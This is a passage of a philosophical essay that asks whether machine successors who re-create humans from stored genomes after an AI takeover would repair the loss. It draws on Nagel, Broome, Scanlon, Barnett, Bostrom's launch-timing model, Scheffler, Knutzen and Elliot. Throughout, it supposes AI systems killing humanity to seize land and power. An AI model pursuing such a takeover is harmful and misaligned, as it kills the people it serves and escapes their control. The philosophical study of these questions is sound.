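The table applies both accounts to three members of one family, assuming the two younger ones would have lived to 80. The weights for psychological connection are invented because McMahan gives no numbers.

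| Who dies | Years lost | Weight for connection | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The dictionary-maker's younger child, aged 1 | 79 | 0.3 | 24 |
| The dictionary-maker, aged 35 | 45 | 0.9 | 41 |
| Her grandmother, aged 85 | 6 | 0.9 | 5 |

On Nagel's account the child loses most, and on McMahan's the mother does. Most parents would probably side with Nagel about a one-year-old. McMahan's account is easier to accept for embryos and for the first weeks of life. Because a child's psychological ties to her future self grow quickly, his account would put a six-year-old's loss much closer to her mother's.

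Both accounts give the grandmother the smallest loss, but it may not be small to her. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is like a cup that about seventy years will fill, so that living longer adds little. He does so partly because what makes extra years unattractive today is mostly illness, loneliness and loss of independence. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would have given up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

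People can disagree about all these weights without changing what re-creation achieves. It doesn't add a day to any of the three lives.

### Making people happy and making happy people

On a person-affecting view, our reason to do good is a reason to make things better *for* people, not to create extra people so that the world contains more benefits. A surgeon who gives a patient twenty more years has benefited someone who would otherwise have been worse off. Successors who create a child with eighty good years ahead of her have also produced something good, and she may be glad of it later, but she would not have been worse off if they had never created her.

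Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". This fits what most of us think about couples who could have a happy child, which is that they do nothing wrong by deciding not to. The neutrality doesn't extend to misery, since it would be wrong to create a child whose life would be agony. (It is a notorious puzzle why misery should count against creating someone when happiness doesn't count in favour.) So the successors had no duty to create the ten thousand babies, but they must treat the babies decently once they exist.

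John Broome, who named this the intuition of neutrality, found it surprisingly hard to state. Suppose the successors can create no child, create a child who gets 60 good years, or create the same child with 80. If "neutral" means exactly as good, each life is exactly as good as no child, so the two lives are as good as each other. But 80 good years are better for her than 60. Neutrality must therefore mean something looser, in which adding her makes the world neither better nor worse, but not exactly as good either.

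Unfortunately, this looser neutrality lets new people cancel out a killing. Compare three histories:

- *No child*: the dictionary-maker lives out her 45 years, and the successors create nobody.
- *Both*: she lives out her 45 years, and they also create a child who has 30 good years.
- *Replacement*: they kill her and create the same child with 80 good years.

By neutrality, *Both* is no worse than *No child*. In *Replacement*, the dictionary-maker lives 45 years less than in *Both* and the child lives 50 years more, so *Replacement* is better than *Both* if all years count equally. It follows that *Replacement* can't be worse than *No child*. If it were, *No child* would also be better than *Both*, which neutrality rules out. Adding the child was supposed to count for nothing, yet it has made up for a death. Broome called this kind of neutrality greedy. By the same reasoning, adding billions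 of new people could make up for every death in the takeover.

A defender can refuse to count the child's years equally. At the time of the takeover the dictionary-maker exists and the child does not, so on a strict version of the view only the dictionary-maker's years count, and killing her makes things worse. But a strict defender must also ignore everyone else who does not exist yet, including the people who will have to live in a wrecked climate. The answer also seems to depend on when one asks, because four hundred years later the children do exist, so their years count too.

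### What a contractualist can object to

Another approach starts from what people owe each other. According to T. M. Scanlon's version of *contractualism*, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it. Each person objects on her own behalf, based on what she would have to bear. Nobody may add up small complaints from millions of people or appeal to the good of the universe.

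Elizabeth Finneron-Burns applied this test to human extinction in 2017. She considered four reasons for thinking extinction wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilization, cause existing people pain or death, and cause them psychological trauma. She argued that a contractualist can accept only the last two, because particular people suffer them. People who will never exist have no standpoint from which to reject anything. The end of civilization is a contractualist objection only insofar as someone has to live through it or loses something by it.

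The dictionary-maker could reasonably reject any principle that allowed machines to kill her for land, and the successors can't answer her objection by pointing to the habitat. They might have eased the trauma a little by announcing their plans early. Someone watching the oceans warm may despair less if she believes there will be humans again in four hundred years, but she will be just as frightened for her children.

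In *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) criticize how Finneron-Burns and Johann Frick treat merely possible people. Finneron-Burns and Frick both deny that preventing possible people from being born makes extinction wrong, whereas Beard and Kaczmarek hold that future people may have a claim to exist. If they do, the successors would meet real claims by creating people from the thawed genomes. It is hard to see whose claims these would be, though, because a modest archive of DNA could yield far more possible people than anyone could create. Even if Beard and Kaczmarek are right, creating a child with a claim to exist would not meet the dictionary-maker's claim to go on living.

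Contractualism is a theory about which acts are wrong, and it cannot be used alone to rank outcomes. A contractualist can say that the takeover wronged the dead and that nothing the successors do later answers their complaint. She needs Nagel's account, or something like it, to add that the world still contains a loss.

### Barnett's comparison with ageing

The people a takeover would kill will die eventually anyway. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics and ethics of AI, centred an argument on this fact in 2024.

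Barnett points out that machines that wiped out humanity would probably build a civilization of their own, so utilitarians cannot simply assume that an empty universe would follow. He thinks extinction by AI would be bad mainly, though not only, because everyone alive at the time would die. He calls that a tragedy, but he does not think it would be far worse than what the same people already face. Billions of them will die over the next several decades unless medical advances radically extend life.

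Barnett suspects that people who find extinction much worse than this care about the species itself as well as the individuals in it. He calls their attitude "human species preservationism" and rejects it as a bias in favour of one species. As an example, he says a preservationist would accept a hundred-year delay in a cure for ageing, and the billions of premature deaths it would cause, to lower the probability of extinction by one percentage point.

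He would rather give priority to people who are alive now or will be within about a century. For their sake, he wants AI to share human preferences, including one of the strongest, the wish not to die. But he also thinks these people would lose a great deal if AI came late, because it could make them much richer and let them live much longer. He notes that people already drive cars, although their lifetime chance of dying in one is above 1%.

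Barnett relies on a model by the economist Chad Jones. On one standard assumption about how much people gain from extra income, Jones found that even a one-in-three chance of extinction could be worth taking. If the benefit of extra income shrinks faster as people get richer, the tolerable risk is much lower, unless AI also cuts death rates. Barnett guesses that delaying AI is bad for existing people if the risk of extinction is below about one in three. He accepts that a brief pause could be good for them if it made AI much safer, but he doubts it would.

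How the loss from dying of ageing compares with the loss from dying in a takeover depends on the lifespan used as the baseline. Bostrom's figures are 40 years left for the average person today and 1,400 if medicine could stop ageing. If the baseline is a normal lifespan, the average person loses 40 years in a takeover that kills everyone now and none to ageing. If the baseline is 1,400 more years, the average person loses 1,400 years in the takeover and 1,360 to ageing, which is 97% as much.

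Nagel gives Barnett some support for using the longer measure, because he denied that a misfortune stops being one when it happens to everybody. If we were all certain to die in agony, he wrote, the agony would be no less unpleasant. But on the deprivation account, the loss depends on what would really have happened if the person had not died, so the 1,400 years are relevant only if treatments for ageing were on the way. On either measure, the takeover takes 40 more years from each person than ageing does. A woman who learns that she will die tonight instead of in 40 years would get little comfort from hearing that she might have reached 1,400 with better medicine.

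Barnett's comparison would no longer apply if life extension had already arrived when the machines took over, and his wording allows for this. Nobody would have been about to die of old age, so each victim of the takeover would lose all 1,400 years.

Consent distinguishes a takeover from aging more clearly. In a takeover, AIs kill people who would have refused, whereas nobody inflicts aging on us, even though we never agreed to it. This makes the takeover a far greater wrong, although the lack of consent doesn't increase the years of life people lose.

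It matters less that the deaths come all at once. At the present rate of 170,000 a day, it would take more than 130 years for 8.3 billion people to die. When deaths come gradually, the living can comfort each other, but they also grieve more in total, because people who all die together leave nobody bereaved. If each victim loses the same number of years either way, someone who counts only harms to particular people will struggle to explain why eight billion deaths in a day are worse than eight billion over a century.

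Barnett's argument is weakest in dealing with the absence of survivors. The dictionary-maker wants her children to outlive her, and they probably will if she dies of old age, but not in the takeover. Suppose a person's life goes worse when the people she loves most come to harm, even if she never learns of it, as Nagel's point about the betrayed man suggests. Then she loses more in the takeover than her own 45 years, and the same is true of nearly every parent. This follows from what existing people care about, which is usually more than their own future experiences, and requires no preference for the human species.

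### Deaths during a delay

On this view, deaths from ordinary causes such as heart disease are lasting losses too. About 62 million people die each year, and re-creating humanity would not bring them back either. If a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, would cure most of what kills them, then each year people delay it, another 62 million die who might have lived for centuries. This is a difficulty for anyone who opposes building advanced AI because it might kill everyone.

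Bostrom examines this trade-off in his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves out future generations, which dominated his earlier work because of their enormous numbers. He prefers to compare AI companies' work to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient, whereas critics often compare it to Russian roulette.

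His simplest model allows two choices, launching a superintelligence immediately or never. If it kills everyone with probability *x* and otherwise gives them 1,400 years, launching raises average life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than the 40 years they would otherwise have left, which is true for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years of life, the limit drops to 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. These limits apply to the risk that everyone dies. Greenblatt expects a takeover to kill only about half of people, so the tolerable risk of a takeover would be higher.

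In a more realistic model, people can wait while safety research reduces the risk. The table gives the wait that, according to Bostrom, maximizes the life expectancy of people alive today.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
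| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

Each year's fall in risk is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. The longest waits come when the initial risk is very high or when safety research moves at a moderate pace. Very slow research achieves little while people die waiting, and very fast research soon ends the danger.

Other assumptions change the numbers. If people value each year of life 3% less than the year before, a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies waiting 29 years to launch. People may also value their thousandth year less than their next one. As Bostrom says, few of us would accept a coin flip between doubling our remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In a later model, he assumes that safety research speeds up once researchers have the finished system to study. The best plan is then often to finish the system quickly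 and pause for months or a few years before full deployment.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. An 80-year-old or someone seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not survive a long wait, while a healthy 20-year-old can wait longer. He thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would generally favour launching sooner.

The model overstates the harm of waiting because, to give people an average of 40 more years, it assumes everyone has the same 2.5% chance of dying each year. In a world of 8.3 billion people, that would mean more than 200 million deaths a year, over three times the real number. The true rate is about 0.75%, because most people are still young and most deaths come late in life. Using that rate in Bostrom's formula, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by a tenth each year grows from eight months to about eleven years. This overcorrects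 a little, since people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. As a rough rule, a year's delay is good for existing people if it cuts the risk of universal death by more than 0.75 percentage points, because about that share of them would die during the year.

### Replies to Bostrom

Critics mostly objected to what the calculation counted. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, said it leaves out some preferences of ordinary people. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and they may want to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that wanting one's children to do well favours a later launch, but wanting to save one's parents favours an earlier one. He also said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth. He thought it might be one of several views within a sensible moral outlook, and he wanted to find out what it implied.

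Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum where the discussion took place, was harsher, comparing the approach to advising someone who does not want to die and does not care whom he kills to avoid it. The comparison is unfair to a view that counts every living person's life equally. Habryka's more serious objection was that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. If medieval alchemists had offered a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of killing everyone, people following the simple model would have accepted.

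Habryka thinks existing people care strongly about humanity's future, so one cannot serve their interests while ignoring it. Another commenter doubted this, citing falling birth rates and a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which participants did not find human extinction uniquely bad when asked the question in its plainest form. But even modest concern for the future can change the result of Bostrom's model. A commenter re-ran it assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months, and could still expect to live about 1,000 years.

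The same commenter proposed testing the simple model on a plan to kill 97% of people today so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. The simple model also favours this plan, because average life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 42. Almost everyone would find the plan appalling, but for anyone who cares at all about later generations it is better than a 97% chance that everybody dies, because the survivors could have descendants.

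Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises and was never a test of what is acceptable. He added that killing a random group of people may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the numbers match. This is a reasonable defence of the paper, but it implies that someone who cares about existing people has to consider more than their average lifespan.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom complains that Bostrom does not discuss consent. A heart patient decides for herself whether to have the operation, but a few people would decide for everyone whether to develop superintelligence. Haggstrom thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, though he does not ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. He expects that ordinary people would reject even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the prospect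 of living to 1,000. A contractualist could add that someone who would rather keep her remaining 40 years has her own objection, and that longer lives for other people do not remove that objection.

Some critics also denied that slowing AI harms the people who die in the meantime. One commenter said that delayed medical progress is a forgone benefit rather than a grave harm. This may show that a regulator who holds back a dangerous technology does not kill anyone, but a patient who dies a year before the cure still loses just as many years of life. Others argued that ordinary medical research might slow ageing without superintelligence, or that doctors might preserve people until a cure exists. Bostrom agreed that progress of this kind would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years for safer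 AI would carry less risk of death than waiting ten years does now.

Bostrom says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire. But the analysis poses a problem for people who oppose building superintelligence only because of the deaths it might cause. They have to accept that some risk is worth taking, and how much depends on how soon the cures would come and how quickly the danger would fall.

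### A succession that kills nobody

On a strict person-affecting view, almost nothing has gone wrong in the succession in which the machines kill nobody and humanity dies out through falling birth rates. Nobody has lost a year of life, and the people who might have come later never existed to be harmed. If the successors grew ten thousand babies four centuries afterwards, there would be very little loss for this to repair.

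Some successions might even be good for existing people. If machines cured ageing and gave everyone alive another 1,360 years on average, a person who cared only about lifespan and comfort should prefer their rule to a human future with ordinary medicine. Barnett comes close to this view when he says that each generation can choose only how it will be replaced. People can either die of old age over several decades and leave the world to younger humans, or develop advanced AI, which has some chance of letting them live much longer but risks leaving the world to machines.

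Someone who held this view would demand very different things from the successors than a total utilitarian would. She would ask them to spare everyone alive and then cure ageing, and she would happily give up the habitat and all its descendants in return.

She could still object to some bloodless successions. If the machines sterilized people who wanted children, they would harm those people without shortening their lives. The last generations might also suffer from knowing they were the last, which Finneron-Burns would count as a reason against extinction. But the machines might be able to prevent that suffering with kindness, distraction or drugs. If they did, and if people had stopped having children by choice, a strict person-affecting view would give her no grounds to object on anyone's behalf.

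## The view that interrupted projects and relationships cannot be resumed

Counting life-years leaves out what people were doing with them. When the machines took over, the dictionary-maker was bringing up two children and writing a book that she hoped people would use after her death. Some philosophers think that ending such projects and relationships is a separate kind of loss, which new people cannot make up for no matter how long or happily they live.

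Suppose the successors kept the family's genomes. Four hundred years later they raise a woman with the dictionary-maker's genes and give her two babies with the children's genes. She may love them just as much, but the dictionary-maker loved her own two children, and they are dead. If all that mattered was that the world contain this kind of love, the successors would have restored what they took.

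*Conservatisms about the Valuable* (Nebel 2021) recounts Diotima's claim in Plato's *Symposium* that all beautiful people share the same beauty, which makes beauty itself the proper object of love. A lover who believed this should be willing to swap one partner for another who was just as beautiful. Nebel thinks we should care about the individual and not merely about the individual's value. He cites Robert Nozick, who wrote that when we respond to someone's value, we act for that person's sake.

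A critic can answer that love is a bias, though a good one to have. Parents would refuse a world in which they had happier relationships with different children, but their refusal doesn't show that the other world would be worse. The critic could add that a mother who dies loses, among other good things, the years she would have had with her children, so most of the lost relationship would already count as part of the harm to the people who died.

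An interrupted relationship is a further loss when the successors can revive some of the dead but not others. Suppose they revive the dictionary-maker but cannot revive her children. She gets her 45 years, so she has lost nothing if we count only life-years. The successors offer her two babies from the habitat. She might come to love them, but she would keep grieving for her own children, like parents who lose a child and later have another.

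Relationships are harder to restore than lives, because a friendship can resume only if both friends are revived. If the successors revived a random half of the dead, they would reunite only a quarter of the pairs of friends, and a family of four would have one chance in sixteen of all being revived. If they revived a random tenth, they would reunite one pair in a hundred.

### Wanting the thing itself to last

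A restoration might do more for projects, because they can outlive the people who work on them. An essay in the New Statesman (2020) gives examples of work that depends on future generations. Medical researchers and political activists know they may die before others reach their goals. Philosophy, literature, sport and religion give meaning to people's lives partly because they span generations. Other activities matter because they pass on wisdom and traditions, as the dictionary was supposed to do.

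Samuel Scheffler, in *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), asked readers to imagine that they will live out their natural lives but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expected many of their activities, such as cancer research, to seem pointless to them. If they also learned that machines elsewhere in the solar system would grow ten thousand children four centuries later, a composer might still see a point in her work, since somebody may play her quartet. A cancer researcher probably wouldn't, because machines that can grow children from stored genomes would be unlikely to need her notes. A football coach would still have no younger players to develop.

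Scheffler thinks that valuing something includes seeing reasons to preserve it. Someone who values a language wants that language to last, and the promise of a richer one later doesn't satisfy her. Nebel sets out the reasoning. Valuing a thing involves attachment to it, attachment requires acquaintance, and nobody can be acquainted with something that doesn't exist yet. So the dictionary-maker can't be attached to whatever language the children in the habitat will speak.

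Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, reached a similar conclusion without relying so heavily on anyone's attachments. He defended a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something of greater value could replace it. Cohen thought that someone who happily destroys a fine statue because that is the only way to produce a slightly better one treats the first statue as a mere vessel for beauty. Critics of the total view similarly object that it treats people as containers for well-being, and Cohen extended this objection to things.

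Either way, the takeover destroyed things worth keeping, and no later culture, however splendid, undoes that loss. But Cohen's principle protects valuable things that exist, and Nebel points out that it gives no reason to restore those that have gone. It can even favour their replacements. Suppose scholars have a second book of Aristotle's *Poetics* that Averroes forged, and could recover the lost original only by destroying the forgery. Nebel thinks they would have reason to do so, whereas Cohen's principle gives them reason only to keep the forgery. Similarly, if the successors had built a beautiful city in the dictionary-maker's valley after four hundred years, Cohen's principle would give a reason to keep the city rather than return the valley to humans.

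Scheffler's account has a different difficulty, because the takeover kills everyone who had the attachments. According to Toby Handfield, the main reasons for prolonging our species are of this partial kind and will come from the attachments and projects of its final few generations. Such attachments give people alive today strong reasons to prevent a takeover. But four centuries later, it is less clear who would have reason to regret the loss of the language, unless the children in the habitat came to care about it. One could say that the dead speakers are still worse off, but then the loss of the language is a further harm to them rather than a separate loss.

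Nebel prefers to base the reason for preserving valuable things on concern for their own good, so it applies to those whose lives can go well or badly. That includes the dictionary-maker and her children, but it includes a language only if something can be good or bad for the language itself, which is hard to believe.

### Whether humanity would be the same humanity

Johann Frick argued in 2017 that humanity has *final value*, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake and not only because it is useful. He had in mind its capacities for language and reason, its art and science, its sensitivity to moral reasons and its sense of history. To show that more is at stake than the survival of a species, he imagined a world in which each generation dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born. The species continues in this world, but nobody has parents, traditions or knowledge of earlier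 people.

The children in the habitat would be better off than those in Frick's case, whom the successors tell nothing, perhaps because children who know nothing are easier to manage. The habitat's children have the old libraries, and the machines have told them where they came from. Machines raise the first ten thousand, but those ten thousand could raise children of their own, so there would be families again by the second generation. Most of what is missing in Frick's world would return in the habitat within a few decades.

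Frick also denies that cherishing something commits us to wanting more of it. On the total view, the existence of ten thousand people in a habitat for a million years would have almost no value compared with the future humanity lost. On Frick's view, they might preserve much of humanity's value if they flourished.

It matters, though, whether the successors would belong to the same humanity. Finneron-Burns criticizes Frick for being unclear about what he wants to preserve. We can cherish the Great Sphinx without building a second one, but she thinks humanity is more like a forest, which lasts only if new trees keep replacing the old. If someone felled every tree and sowed the ground with stored seed four centuries later, most people would probably call the result a new forest of the same kind. The successors can restore what had final value if that value belongs to the kind, but not if it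 belongs to the particular humanity that painted Lascaux and wrote the *Poetics*, because they would be a second humanity even though they had read about the first.

### A relay race that lasts for lifetimes

Scheffler and Frick are mainly concerned with keeping something going. Knutzen (2023), in *Unfinished Business*, thinks this misses a common reaction to the thought of extinction, that humanity isn't done yet. Our ancestors took about a million years to move from one type of stone tool to the next, but only about 250 years to get from discovering cells to editing genes, so stopping now would mean stopping near the beginning.

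Knutzen distinguishes between two kinds of value. *Perpetuation-value* is the value of continuing an activity that has no finishing point, such as making art. *Progress-value* is the value of completing a project that has a goal, or of getting closer to that goal. For example, the goal of science is a systematic understanding of nature, and people can move towards it even if they never reach it. The goal must be worth reaching for its own sake, since there is no point in finishing a worthless project just because someone started it.

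Knutzen argues that progress can be valuable even if it makes nobody better off. He asks us to imagine two futures in which people are equally well off, but only in one do they discover how common intelligent life is in the universe. The future with the discovery still seems more meaningful. A sceptic might compare such achievements to people holding lights across a continent to form a pattern that nobody will ever see. Knutzen answers that scientists, unlike the people holding the lights, are pursuing something worthwhile and can find meaning in their part of it.

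Knutzen imagines a relay race that lasts for several lifetimes to explain how the dead can share in a later success. The early runners never see the finish, but if their team wins, they win too. He does not treat the team as a being with interests of its own, and he says that the value of scientific progress does not depend on which particular people continue the work, though some future human beings must.

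Taken at face value, this means that a restoration could resume physics. The children are human beings, and the archive contains physics up to the day the machines took over. If the children learn it and go further, humanity's work in physics will only have been interrupted for four hundred years.

But continuing a scientific project takes more than a written record. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to build a new type of laser. He found none that had succeeded by using published articles alone. The successful ones had learned from people who already knew how to do it. No living human could teach the children in this way. The machines might, if they had learned the skills from human scientists. That would preserve the know-how, though the new scientists would be trained by the machines that had killed the previous ones.

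A project also needs members, and past interruptions suggest that membership can survive a break in teaching. The Wampanoag people of Massachusetts had gone more than a century without a native speaker of their language when some of them began reviving it in the 1990s, using old documents including a seventeenth-century Bible. They were still Wampanoag, and the language was still theirs to revive. The Olympic Games are a weaker example of resumption. Their founders restarted them in 1896 after a gap of some 1,500 years, and although the modern Games are well worth having, few people would say that they resumed an ancient Greek festival in honour of Zeus.

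People can join a scientific project without having known its earlier members. Gregor Mendel published his work on inheritance in peas in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until botanists rediscovered it in 1900, sixteen years after his death. He had not taught them, but they made him a founder of genetics. This suggests that the children could join the old scientific team if they wanted to and the successors let them. Joining a religion or a village's singing tradition would be harder, because existing members usually take in new ones, and there would be no existing members.

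Although the dictionary is a project with a goal, it may still be impossible to finish. Its maker had reached the letter M and remembered the rest of the words from her grandmother's kitchen, including the one for the skin on boiled milk. Neither woman ever recorded them. A physicist can rediscover a lost equation because nature hasn't changed, but nobody can rediscover these words after both women have died.

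### Why new projects might be enough

Masny (2025), in *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, accepts for the sake of argument that a whole history can be meaningful, but disputes the conclusions Knutzen draws from this. Masny starts from Susan Wolf's account of individual lives, on which meaning comes from active engagement in worthwhile projects one cares about. If collective meaning works the same way, projects such as art and the protection of human rights contribute to it, as science does. Art, unlike the construction of the Sagrada Família in Barcelona, will never be completed, so the reasons for continuing it have no natural end.

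Those reasons also do not require a project that is already under way. Someone who drifts through life doing nothing worthwhile has a reason to start, and Masny thinks a humanity that had never attempted science or art would have one too. Knutzen, by contrast, has to say that his reason for thinking extinction bad would not apply if humanity had never taken on projects with goals, or had finished them all. He admits that this sounds implausible and replies that there are other reasons against extinction.

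Masny also denies that a longer history is better in itself. A history in which billions of people complete science in fifty years is plausibly as meaningful as one in which the same number of people complete it with the same effort over five thousand years.

These arguments make a restoration look better. The children would not have to prove that they belonged to the old team, since they could start worthwhile projects of their own. The four-hundred-year gap would not be a loss in itself. Masny concludes that reasons based on meaning resemble reasons based on well-being, because both concern the good things that extinction would prevent. Anyone who agrees might calculate the remaining loss much as a supporter of the total view does, but count meaning as well as happiness. The resemblance isn't complete, since Wolf thinks we should want enough meaning rather than as much as possible, and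 Masny leaves open whether a history could have enough.

But individual lives also give us reason to doubt that new projects make up for old ones. A surgeon who loses all her memories at 40 might retrain as a gardener and find the work just as worthwhile. Her life would have meaning both before and after, but most of us would still think she had lost something, and would be glad if she recovered enough of her old skill to go back to surgery. If histories are like lives in the way Masny supposes, a history that breaks off and starts again has probably lost something too.

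### Wasted sacrifices

Patrick Kaczmarek and SJ Beard argued in 2020 that letting humanity die out could wrong people who are already dead. They imagine a stranger, Michael, who gives part of his liver to Jeff, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies within four months. Michael had no duty to help, but Jeff seems to have wronged him by wasting the gift. Many people in the past also gave up a great deal so that later generations could live better, and extinction would waste some of what they gave.

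Finneron-Burns, in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021), objects that it is unclear what it means to realize the benefits of a sacrifice. She also argues that trust requires an agreement, so if you give your neighbours a million dollars in the hope that they will pay for their children's education, they don't betray you by spending it on a new kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, reply that the neighbours do betray a kind of trust, though they may be justified, because it might be too much to ask them to give up the kitchen. A sacrifice becomes more worthwhile as more good comes of it, with no sharp line between sacrifices that were worthwhile and those that weren't.

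If this loss comes in degrees, a restoration can undo part of it, but only when the new people benefit from what the dead gave. A volunteer who died testing a vaccine gets nothing if the machines protect ten thousand new children with better medicine instead of that vaccine. But a poet who ruined her health to finish a book gets something if the children read it.

The successors inherited everything that humans had built, so they may owe more than the children do. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that such debts have limits, one of which is that nobody can oblige another person to sacrifice more than she did herself. The dictionary-maker gave up her evenings, so she could perhaps ask the children for a few of theirs, but she couldn't ask them to spend their lives preserving her world.

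This argument covers only part of the loss. Most of the people who died in the takeover were not making a sacrifice at the time, and a man building a boat for his own pleasure had not entrusted anything to anyone.

### Perfect copies

With good enough records, the successors might reproduce a village down to its jokes and recipes. Would anything then be missing? Environmentalists have faced a similar question. In *Faking Nature* (1982), Robert Elliot considers a mining company that wants to clear sand dunes for minerals and promises to rebuild them exactly as they were. The *restoration thesis*, as he calls it, is the claim that creating something of equal value later makes up for the destruction. An official inquiry into sand mining on Fraser Island in Australia had rejected that claim. It concluded that even if all the plants could grow back, mining would permanently destroy the impression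 of a wild, uncultivated island.

Elliot defends such verdicts by comparing nature to art. Suppose you expect a Vermeer for your birthday and receive an exact replica of one that no longer exists. You would be disappointed even if no expert could tell the difference, because you wanted a painting that Vermeer had made. In another example, he treasures a delicate bone carving until he learns that the carver killed someone to get the bone. The object has not changed, but he no longer values it as he did. Elliot concludes that where a thing came from can be part of what makes it valuable. A forest that people replant after strip-mining is far better than a plastic one, but it lacks the original's continuity with the past. He thinks even a forest that grows back by itself lacks that continuity.

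Many human traditions, like wilderness, are valued partly for their continuous history. When a village sings a wedding song that its people have sung for three hundred years, part of what they value is that their great-grandparents sang it too. Children who learned the song from recordings after a break in the tradition could sing it beautifully, but they would lack that continuity. If the AIs told them that people had never stopped singing it, they would be like the wilderness lover in Elliot's example who happily walks through a forest without knowing it was replanted.

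Applying Elliot's argument to the children themselves would be a bad mistake. A child is worth no less because machines grew her from a stored genome, just as no one is worth less because her parents met during a war. The argument concerns things that people value partly for their history, which may include the wedding song, but a person's worth doesn't depend on her origins.

Andrew Light, in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, replies that forgery is often the wrong comparison. He separates *malicious* restorations, which people promise in order to excuse the damage, from *benevolent* ones, which nobody uses to excuse it. A benevolent restoration is more like mending a painting. If a road accident damages the middle panel of a three-panel work and a skilled restorer repairs it, Light thinks the whole work keeps its value.

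By this test, machines that planned the killing on the assumption that they could always bring humans back later would be malicious restorers, while later machines that regretted what their predecessors had done would be benevolent. But the comparison with a painting helps only if much of the original survives. If some human communities had lived through the takeover, new people could have joined them and helped to sustain them. In the habitat, no such communities remain, so the restorers have to recreate everything.

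Light also uses a distinction that the philosopher Mark Sagoff drew after a man attacked Michelangelo's *Pietà* in 1972. A *purist* restorer cleans a work and reattaches the original pieces, while an *integral* restorer fills the gaps with new ones. Sagoff argued that integral restoration makes the curator a joint author, so the result is no longer simply a Michelangelo. Reviving the dead, if it were possible, would be like reattaching original pieces. Re-creating humanity from genomes and libraries would be integral restoration, and the resulting culture would be partly the successors' work. But Light thinks a benevolent restoration of nature can come closer to the value of the original if it sustains itself. Similarly, if the children's descendants changed the wedding song over three centuries of their own weddings, they would have a real tradition, though a new one.

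This need not be a problem for consequentialists, who judge acts by their consequences. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021), a response to Cohen, points out that they can count historical significance among the things that make something valuable for its own sake. They could then agree that the copy is worth less than the original and count the difference as a loss. But enough of the other values could then outweigh historical significance. The paper allows that we may still have stronger reason to preserve historically significant things than to promote their value, and counting the loss this way leaves out that part of Cohen's view.

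### Projects that the successors finish first

During a four-hundred-year gap, the machines would probably continue to advance science. The restored humans might start from the last human physics paper in the archive, then learn that the machines had solved its problem three centuries earlier. They could not resume that project because it would already be finished.

On Knutzen's account, it matters whether the machines belong to the same team as the human scientists who came before them. If they do, because they learned science from humans and carried it on, the team has succeeded without needing help from the humans born after the restoration. If they don't, another team has made the discoveries first. The restoration does little for science as a human project in either case. Finneron-Burns draws on Bernard Williams to explain why someone might mind this. It may make no difference from the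 point of view of the universe who makes a discovery, but it can matter to us that humans do.

If mathematicians wanted only to know which statements are true, a machine's proof would achieve their goal. But if they solve problems mainly to understand the subject, people would still have to understand the proof, and the children could spend generations doing so. They would be learning more than discovering, though they might sometimes see things the machine missed.

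The successors could also hide their results and let the children work everything out again. This might give the children the excitement of discovery, but only by deceiving them. If the successors admitted that they had the answers but declined to share them, physics would become more like a puzzle that someone else had already solved.

Activities with no finishing point, such as singing and friendship, are safer because nobody can finish them on someone else's behalf. Millions of people still play chess, although computers have beaten the best human players since the 1990s. But these activities also suffer most from a gap, because they depend on people who practise them, whereas a scientific problem can be recorded and taken up again later if nobody else has solved it.

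### Projects that would have ended anyway

It can look strange to call the interruption of projects and relationships a lasting loss, since people lose friends and abandon projects all the time. Languages disappear every decade, and most unfinished dictionaries are never completed. Every friendship the takeover cut off would have ended in death within about a century anyway, and few of the projects then under way would still have been recognizable after four hundred years.

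Part of this objection is right. The loss of relationships would be large but limited, since they would have lasted no longer than the people in them. Some things we value are also supposed to end. A student band has not failed if it breaks up after graduation, and Nebel observes that we have no reason to preserve sandcastles or chalk drawings for ever, even if we could.

If preserving a form of life were all that mattered, the takeover might count as an effective way to do it, because a culture may survive better in an archive than among its heirs. The dictionary-maker's descendants would have borrowed foreign words and dropped much of the grammar. The children in the habitat, who learn from old recordings, might speak more like her grandmother than her own great-great-grandchildren would have.

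That can't be right, because traditions normally change without a break between generations. Parents and children went on understanding each other as Latin gradually became Italian and Spanish. Even when a tradition does die out, other people usually survive to remember it, take over its useful parts or decide that something else is worth more of their time. The takeover ended all the traditions together and left nobody who could do any of this. The dictionary-maker's daughter might also have ended the dictionary, by finding it dull and leaving it in a drawer, but the language was hers too, and she would have been entitled to let it go.

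## The view that humanity would lose authorship of its own future

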